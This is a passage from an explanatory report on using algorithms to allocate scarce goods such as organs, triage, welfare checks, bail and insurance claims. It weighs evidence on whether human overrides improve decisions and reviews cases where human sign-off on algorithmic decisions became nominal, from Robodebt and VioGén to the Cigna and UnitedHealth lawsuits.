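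The draft also recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life if researchers can develop reliable ones. This would change the goal of allocation as well as the prediction. A patient with PSC may live for years with severe itching, infections and exhaustion, and a score based only on survival counts those years the same as healthy ones. The new scheme could therefore save fewer years of life than the present one and still do better by its own standard. Comparing the two schemes only by deaths would leave out what patients had asked for.

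The charity PSC Support reports that adjustments agreed by the scheme's own advisers had gone unimplemented for more than five years. A formula applies an error to every patient until someone changes the software, whereas a doctor who learns of a problem can act on it the next day. Transplant centres still allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped themselves, and PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors could use them to help people whom the score had disadvantaged. It wants to keep this arrangement until the new system has proved fair. This account from one patient group describes doctors using their discretion to make up for a fault in a rule, but nobody has measured whether their choices saved more lives overall.

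Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant, reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would follow.

### Missed emergencies and waiting times

In emergency triage, the goal is usually to treat the most urgent patients first. A nurse who rates a patient too low may leave someone having a heart attack in the waiting room, while rating a patient too high sends them ahead of someone who needs the bed more. A system that called every patient urgent would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless for deciding whom to treat first.

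*Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses rated the patient's urgency too low in 3.3% of visits and too high in 28.9%. They recognised about two thirds of the patients who turned out to be most seriously ill. The study used existing records to measure how nurses performed and did not test an alternative.

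A prospective study suggests that software can help nurses triage emergency patients. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) compared three American emergency departments before and after they introduced a system that estimates each patient's risk and recommends a triage level. They reported that triage became more accurate and that patients reached a treatment area sooner. The study was not randomised, so changes in staffing or patient numbers might explain part of the gain. Nurses also kept the final say, so the study does not directly estimate how the software would perform alone.

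Language models have done well at judging urgency from written records. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 notes on 10,000 pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair was more urgent. It chose correctly in 89% of pairs. On a set of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a doctor scored 86%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better. But the doctor in this test had only the same notes as the model, while a doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and sweating.

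Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in the journal *Science* that found a much larger advantage for AI in diagnosis, a related task. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. The system diagnosed one simulated patient at a time and never had to decide whom to treat first. Better diagnosis would improve the information used in triage, but a hospital with two critically ill patients and one free bed would still need a rule for choosing between them.

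Even a good triage study can count a correct rating as a mistake. If a nurse rates a patient as urgent and the team treats an infection within minutes, the patient may go home the next day, and the rating will look too high in the record. Some of the 28.9% in California could be patients who would have gotten worse without early attention. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning departments to use the software in some weeks and not in others, as long as they compared deaths and waiting times and not just the ratings.

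### Reassigning homelessness services

Outcomes are even harder to define outside medicine. *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2019) studied homelessness services in an American city, where households had received emergency shelter, longer-term housing or help with rent. The researchers used past records to predict how likely each household was to return to the homelessness system after each type of service. They then simulated reassigning households to the same number of places in the way that minimized predicted returns.

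Compared with the original assignment, the new one substantially reduced the number of households predicted to become homeless again, without adding any beds. But it also raised the predicted risk for a significant share of households. An invented example with two families, one housing place and one shelter bed shows how both can happen.

| Family | Risk of return after shelter | Risk of return after housing |
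|---|---|---|
| First family | 50% | 40% |
| Second family | 45% | 15% |

If a caseworker gives the housing to the first family, the expected number of returns is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. Giving it to the second family lowers the number to 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 but leaves the first family worse off, although that family was already at higher risk than the second with either service. A caseworker who wanted to help the family in the greatest difficulty would therefore have chosen the first. The difference of 0.20 is an outcome loss only if the goal is to reduce returns.

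Selective labels also affect the predictions, because caseworkers chose services for reasons that the records may not contain. If they offered housing mainly to families who seemed able to manage a tenancy, those families would have done well anyway, and the simulation would overstate the benefit of housing. The outcome measure is also imperfect, since a family that moves to another city or sleeps on a relative's floor does not return to the local system and so counts as a success. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but a city should not expect the whole predicted gain.

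### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did test its system on real applicants. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), in MIT Technology Review, describes Smart Check, which the city built to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. The city wanted to find more of the faulty applications while investigating fewer people. To avoid the scandals of other welfare systems, officials chose a type of model that people could inspect, left out nationality and gender, and consulted experts and claimants.

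The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. This is another case of selective labels, because the records covered only applicants whom someone had already found suspicious. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Developers reweighted the training cases, and the difference largely disappeared in tests.

In the 2023 live pilot, which covered roughly 1,600 applications over three months, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

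Tests on old records had suggested that the model was ready, but in the pilot the software did not reduce unnecessary investigations, which was what the city wanted to find out. The pilot was a field test, not a randomised trial, and a longer one might have given more stable results. Still, the human system's outcome was better, or at least no worse and achieved at lower cost. The city learned this cheaply because it had decided beforehand what would count as success and was willing to stop.

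### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government developed a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It had no comparable pilot result that might have led it to abandon the scheme. Software compared the income claimants reported every two weeks with the annual income recorded by the tax office. Where the figures did not seem to match, the government spread the annual income evenly over the year and asked the claimant to prove the result wrong.

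Averaging annual income gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income in those 13 fortnights. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and demand that she repay benefits to which she was fully entitled. The debt would stand unless she could find old payslips.

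No learned predictor was involved, and a clerk using the same averages would have made the same mistake. Automation increased the number of cases. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 cases of mismatched income a year and could ask employers for records before raising a debt. The new scheme could start that many in a week because it passed this work to the claimants. An official who handled the woman's file would have had a chance to notice that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

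The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful type of Australian public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from families of people who killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

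These figures come from court proceedings and a public inquiry, so they measure the scheme's harm but don't compare it with the results of manual decisions, some of which would also have been wrong. But the scheme failed in its goal of saving public money, because the government had to repay what it had collected and compensate claimants. While the scheme was running, officials could count each debt as a saving, so money collected from people who owed nothing appeared in the same total as real overpayments.

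## Whether a human with the final say improves the decision

After failures such as Robodebt, an obvious remedy is to let the algorithm recommend and give a person the final say. Much professional guidance favours this arrangement. Kourounis and colleagues compared ethical guidelines from bodies including UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the European Union for their transplant position paper, and found that human oversight was one of the shared themes.

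The case for giving a human the final say is strong. A surgeon may know that a patient has developed an infection before anyone enters it in a registry. A nurse can see that a recorded weight of 700 kg should be 70. If the decision turns out badly, the patient knows whom to ask. Kourounis and colleagues cite British research in which transplant recipients were open to AI but wanted clinicians to stay clearly responsible for high-stakes decisions.

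But the surgeon who knows about the infection may also overrule the ranking on a hunch. Kourounis and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They think it is most likely among less experienced clinicians and under time pressure.

### Ten overrides

Giving a human the final say improves outcomes only if sound overrides gain more in total than mistaken ones lose. That depends on both how often people are right and how much is at stake in each case. A surgeon who overrides a liver ranking ten times, for example, could be right most of the time and still do more harm than good if the few mistakes are serious enough.

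| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surgeon | 7, each gaining half a year of life | 3, each losing 2 years | 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 years |
| Second surgeon | 4, each gaining 3 years | 6, each losing 1 year | 12 − 6 = +6 years |

The first surgeon is right more often but does more harm than good. The share of overrides that must be right to break even is:

break-even share = average loss when wrong ÷ (average gain when right + average loss when wrong)

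For the first surgeon this is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, and for the second it is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. A hospital that records only how often its surgeons are right cannot tell whether their overrides help patients.

### People and AI together in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

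People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A hospital that now relies on doctors alone would probably gain by giving them an algorithm, but it might gain more by letting the algorithm decide.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The same pattern appears in two tasks from a single set of experiments, which had the same design and equally accurate AI.

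| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, giving people the final say works best on tasks they already do well, so it works worst where there was the most reason to bring in an algorithm.

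Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and had AI agents find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, so we can't use either average to predict what would happen in a particular hospital. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably tested models weaker than today's.

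### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested an algorithm on a real allocation problem, deciding which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. American child protection agencies receive more reports than they can investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which families to visit, and they choose roughly 30% of reports.

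Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which families' risk scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not reflect the new allegation. The teams heard the allegation before looking up the score, which they could ignore.

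Hospital records later showed an average of 0.21 injury admissions per child where teams had no score, and 29% fewer where they had one. Teams with scores had chosen better which children to investigate, both among those with high scores and among the rest, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest they did this by talking more about custody, siblings and recent changes, because the family's history was already summarised. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

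Teams that saw the scores also seem to have been right when they chose not to investigate high-scoring families. When teams didn't see the scores, the top-scoring children they left uninvestigated later suffered far more harm than average. When teams did see them, such children did about as well as the average child, although this comparison is based on few children.

The trial is strong evidence that a score helps social workers, but weaker evidence that social workers improve on the score. State law did not allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have been worse off if the county had followed the algorithm and skipped a visit the workers chose to make. Even so, the workers with the score did slightly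 better than the algorithm alone, though the difference could be due to chance. An algorithm that also used the allegation might have done better.

### When the score was wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child protection hotline workers a risk score from an algorithm. For more than a year, a software fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, often zeros, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. To check whether workers caught these errors, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

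The highest scores triggered a flag to investigate, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but 57% of those the software had flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Among the families they visited, investigators then offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers had noticed real problems.

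This is good evidence that experienced staff can partly compensate for a faulty algorithm, though they still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those visits may have been justified, since many of the errors were small and even a correct score is only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that the workers could look up the original records and had learned the job before there was a score. Staff trained with the score from the start might not do as well.

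### Judges who overrule the algorithm

The most detailed evidence on how individuals use discretion comes from bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges' one legal aim was to release most defendants while limiting how many missed court or were arrested again. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

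A lenient judge's releases will lead to more misconduct than a strict judge's, even if both judge risk equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, they could get round the selective labels problem by using the results of judges who released more people.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

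Those six resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographics such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. The survey answers are only suggestive, but they fit the court records.

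A court that judged overrides only by their average effect would abolish them, losing the good ones along with the bad. It might instead let its best judges keep their discretion and limit everyone else's, but identifying those judges would take years of records on each one, and the policy would be awkward to defend in public.

### Choosing a patient further down the list

Unlike bail, American kidney allocation involves a scarce resource, although a published rule ranks the patients rather than AI. Hospitals are supposed to consider each patient on the list separately. In *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026) looked for signs that a hospital had instead picked someone further down. They removed cases with an ordinary explanation, such as a child donor, then counted a transplant as targeted if the hospital had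 turned down at least four of its higher-ranked patients simultaneously, either when it responded for the patient who got the kidney or later.

Among 27,793 transplants between 2015 and 2018, the targeted patients had waited 2.20 years on average, compared with 2.64 for other recipients. Patients who had been passed over waited longer for their first offer, 1.64 years compared with 1.37. If the hospitals had been using their knowledge to match kidneys with the patients who would do best, the targeted patients should have survived more often, but overall their survival a year after the transplant was not significantly better. Those passed over did no better either when they eventually received a kidney. One year is a short time in which to detect a good match, so the benefit is uncertain, but the patients passed over did wait longer.

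### Who gains and who loses

Overrides also redistribute goods between groups. The organisations that recover organs can bypass the kidney list if they fear nobody will take a kidney in time, and offer it to a hospital that seems likely to accept. The hospital can then give it to any of its patients. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, found that this happened in 22.6% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024. To see who benefited, they examined 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in order and the other out of order.

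| Recipients | Kidney allocated in order | Kidney allocated out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Median time on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

Patients and kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. The overrides therefore favoured better-off patients without a measurable gain in survival. They may have prevented some kidneys from going to waste, but in each of these pairs the normal process had already found a recipient for the other kidney.

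The racial pattern is less certain than the financial one. *Designing a Better Allocation System for 'Out of Sequence' Deceased Donor Organs* (Glasgow, 2025) describes an earlier analysis in which recipients of these kidneys were more often non-white. Both analyses found that recipients had more private insurance and less dialysis. Hospitals' choices may add to the advantage, since some keep "hot lists" of preferred patients, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025).

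Human discretion can create a gap between groups even if the recommendations contain none. Albright (2023) studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations based on a risk score. Lenient recommendations widened the difference in treatment between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations.

In Colorado, the combination of people and algorithm was fairer than either alone. Teams without the score investigated Black children much more often than others, while teams with it investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills found no measurable increase in harm as a result. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did. Records identified only about 170 of the children (3.6%) as Black,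 so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers followed the score more for Black families or for those in poor neighbourhoods.

### Why some overrides work

People improve on an algorithm most easily when they have information it doesn't use. The Colorado teams had a new allegation that the score didn't include, and their training had told them this. Bail judges had less extra information. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, at hearings that lasted under five minutes. Even so, the best judges found useful facts in the same report that misled their colleagues. Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts matter, so staff need to know which facts the algorithm leaves out and which of those predict the outcome.

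Time probably matters too. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of their cases and had to agree unanimously. The trial did not compare teams with individuals, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed.

Feedback is scarce in all these settings. Selective labels affect people as well as algorithms. A judge never learns which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble, and so can repeat the same mistake for years. To improve feedback, an agency could record a reason for every override and later compare each decision-maker's results with the algorithm's, as the researchers did for the judges.

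Incentives affect how often people override recommendations, which is different from how well they do it. In a later version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, probably because following a recommendation gives judges some protection if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Organ recovery organisations face closure if too few of their organs reach patients, and Glasgow reports that this is one cause of the rise in kidneys allocated out of order. In each case people responded to the risk of blame or closure, and public pressure alone is unlikely to make their judgment more accurate.

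The order of steps may also matter, because someone who sees a score first may never form an independent view. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 doctors in Vienna to judge 59 critically ill patients from their records. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of surviving with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, then gave a final one. The researchers measured how far they moved:

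weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − computer's estimate)

A doctor who starts at 60%, sees the computer's estimate of 30% and settles on 50% has given that estimate a weight of one third, which was the median in the study. Having a view of their own evidently did not stop the doctors from taking the computer's estimate into account, though in 30% of cases they did not move at all. But no group saw the computer's estimate first, and the researchers measured its influence rather than the doctors' accuracy, so the study does not show that judging first leads to better decisions. The Colorado teams, who heard the allegation before the score, are a more encouraging example.

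Explanations are a less dependable remedy. For a random half of the cases, the Vienna doctors saw a chart that supposedly showed the factors behind the estimate, but the researchers had generated its values at random. The chart did not change how much the doctors revised their judgments, yet they later rated their trust in the system at 7 out of 10 with the chart and 4 without it. Kourounis and colleagues warn that when an AI system is wrong, an explanation can make clinicians more confident in the error. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone.

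Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person check a finished recommendation. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways too. For a liver offer, the surgeon could examine the patient and report the new infection, and the software could recalculate the expected benefit. The surgeon would be correcting an input they understand, and would not have to guess how many months the infection takes off the patient's expected survival.

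### Fewer errors to correct

As algorithms improve, the same human reviewer can go from helping to harming. For example, a reviewer might correct half of an algorithm's wrong recommendations but also overturn 5% of its right ones.

| Per 100 cases | Weaker algorithm | Stronger algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 4 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 2 |
| Right recommendations the reviewer overturns | 4 | 4.8 |
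| Net change in correct decisions | +6 | −2.8 |

The reviewer is as skilled in the second column as in the first, but has fewer errors to find and more good recommendations to spoil. This may already be true of some medical tasks. On the very hard cases in Microsoft's diagnosis study, the AI system was right more than twice as often as physicians. A physician who often overruled such a system would have to be unusually good at recognising its mistakes to improve on its diagnoses.

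Unusual cases can still be an exception. Suppose three of the stronger algorithm's four errors fall among ten cases with some odd feature, and the reviewer sees only those ten. The reviewer would correct 1.5 errors and spoil 0.35 good recommendations, a net gain of 1.15. The benefit depends on finding the right ten cases. Missing data, a sudden change in the patient's condition, and a fact the algorithm cannot record are all reasonable signals. The bail results suggest that a reviewer's general feeling that the score looks wrong is a poor signal.

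Better models will probably shrink this group without eliminating it. A language model can read a hotline worker's notes or a surgeon's letter, which the Colorado score could not, so models will be able to use some information that only people can use now. But even an excellent model will err if someone enters the wrong blood group, and it cannot use facts that nobody has written down. A person who has met the patient or visited the family may know such facts.

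Staff who seldom need to override an algorithm may lose the ability to do it well. Kourounis and colleagues recommend periodic "AI-off" practice, in which clinicians work without the system to maintain their own judgment. A hospital could run these sessions on past cases with known outcomes, including some that the algorithm got wrong, to find out which staff still notice its errors.

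## When a human signature hides an algorithmic decision

Practice sessions on past cases may show that staff no longer notice the algorithm's errors. Human control at the hospital is then nominal, because the person who formally decides almost never changes the algorithm's result. That person can explain little about the decision, but their name is on the letter, so a patient or claimant may believe that someone weighed their case.

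### How checking turns into approving

Automation bias is one reason a human signature can hide an algorithmic decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research showing that people sometimes fail to act because an automated system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

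Heavy caseloads make this worse. An official who has to finish 30 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 15 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 40 minutes, the official can read only 11 of them, and the quickest way to get through the other 19 is to accept the score.

Many agencies also ask staff to justify their decisions only when they depart from the algorithm. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a 20-minute form and a supervisor's approval, each override takes longer than the official has for a whole case. Officials also risk more blame for overriding, because they can point to the score if they followed it and it was wrong, but have no such excuse if they overrode a correct one. The requirement is meant to discourage harmful overrides, and the bail studies found many of them. But an agency could ask for a short reason whether staff agree or disagree with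 the algorithm, at least for a random sample of cases.

An official may also be unable to check a score because they can't see the reasons for it. Someone who sees only "risk: 83" can't tell whether the number reflects a real discrepancy in income or a typing error.

Finally, the algorithm may remove most applicants before a person reviews any of them. Suppose 1,000 families apply for 50 places in a housing programme, and software passes the 100 highest-scoring to a committee, which chooses 50. No person reads the other 900 applications, even though the committee appears to exercise strong control because it turns down half the families it considers.

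Better working conditions would not solve everything, because judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, as Green points out.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave each piece of information a score from 0 to 8. The questions sounded open, but the one about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The software placed 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile, whom the system classed as furthest from employment, could get only a narrow range of help.

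Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the software was objective.

The figure is good evidence that the clerks' formal power mattered little, though it may miss some informal changes. A clerk who thought a jobseeker belonged in a different profile could have steered the interview towards another of the 22 answers, which would not count as an override. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, argues that such systems carry norms about unemployed people while appearing purely technical. A clerk who accepted the result also accepted those norms.

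In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules because the government had put important parts of them in a ministerial regulation rather than a statute. The objection was about who had written the rules, so more diligent clerks would not have resolved it.

### VioGén and police protection in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman questions, and software turns her answers into a risk level. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time. At the highest, she gets an alarm button and much closer protection. The risk level helps to allocate limited police time.

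Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Ten years later, officials still put the figure at about 95%, according to a New York Times investigation published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

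The investigation also reported that, since 2007, at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low risk scores. About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported being harmed again.

These figures are alarming, but they do not show that officers would have done better by disagreeing more often. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 women get low scores and 1 in 2,000 of them is later killed, while 2,000 get high scores and 1 in 500 is killed. Four women die in each group, so half of the victims had low scores even though the software correctly identified a group at four times the risk. To judge the officers, researchers would need to know what happened in the 5% of cases the officers changed, and whether the files of the 55 women contained warnings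 that the questionnaire left out.

The women themselves had little chance to point out a mistake. Eticas' audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that only 35% of the women knew their score, and 80% of those it interviewed reported problems with the system. The Interior Ministry had not accepted Eticas' offer of a free internal audit, so the auditors had to reconstruct from outside how the system worked. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

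### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned risk model to choose which applications for childcare allowance its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the highest-scoring applications went to an official, who received no information about why the model had flagged them. Not having Dutch nationality raised an application's risk score. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

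The official who opened a flagged file had real power over the payment but could not judge whether the file had been flagged for good reason. They could not see, for example, that a parent's nationality had contributed to the score. An official who is told only that a file is high-risk is also likely to read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud.

The authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their own contribution might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

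People caused much of this harm directly. Officials chose the harsh reading of the law, courts upheld it for years, and a separate anti-fraud team treated all the clients of some childcare agencies as suspects. The model affected who faced this treatment. An official who understood the score could have dismissed a baseless suspicion, but would still have had to apply the harsh reading to a parent with a missing receipt.

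### American health insurers

Insurers pay claims from a limited pool of premiums, although money saved on one patient may go to shareholders rather than to another patient. Many American states have long required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 on how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off on refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

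That comes to about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. One director had refused 121,000 claims in two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. The letter, signed by a Cigna doctor, said the test was not medically necessary, though the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

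Cigna calls the report biased and incomplete, and denies that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and is used only after patients have received care. Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, defends it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Matching codes against a list may not require a doctor, but if so, the insurer should tell patients that it decided their claims this way and explain why the list excludes their case.

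The other disputed system, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it, and a rival insurer, Humana, has also used it. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the insurance critic Wendell Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. According to Potter, staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, they were free to disagree with individual predictions only rarely. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

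The evidence does not support the "90% error rate" that many reports attribute to nH Predict. The figure comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which alleges that about 90% of refusals were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. On those figures, patients appealed about 200 of every 100,000 refusals and won about 180 of those appeals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and the 90% figure can't be applied to them because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is still worrying, because it means that appeals can correct very few errors, however many there are.

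### The lawsuits in 2026

Patients have sued all three insurers, and none of the cases had reached trial by autumn 2026. The case against UnitedHealth depends on whether people really made the decisions. The judge allowed breach-of-contract claims to proceed because the company had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the promised review.

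The March 2026 order lists the evidence a court considers relevant to this question. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board did. It does not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which refusals were wrong or whether staff stopped exercising judgment.

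Patients in the Humana case allege that the company refuses to give people their nH Predict reports, so they cannot learn the real basis for a denial (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). The court dismissed the claims based on state statutes but let four others proceed, including fraud and breach of contract (*Rule 26(f) Report*, 2025).

A California judge dismissed part of the case against Cigna, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The timetables below come from *Joint Stipulation* (2026) for Cigna, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) for UnitedHealth and *Joint Status Report* (2026) for Humana.

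| Insurer | System | Position in 2026 | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | PxDx | Exchange of documents mostly complete in August | Request to represent all affected patients proposed for 29 October 2026; trial set for 30 November 2027 |
| UnitedHealth | nH Predict | Still gathering evidence | Same request due by 31 December 2026; ready for trial around 6 December 2027 |
| Humana | nH Predict | Still gathering evidence in July | Same request not yet filed in July |

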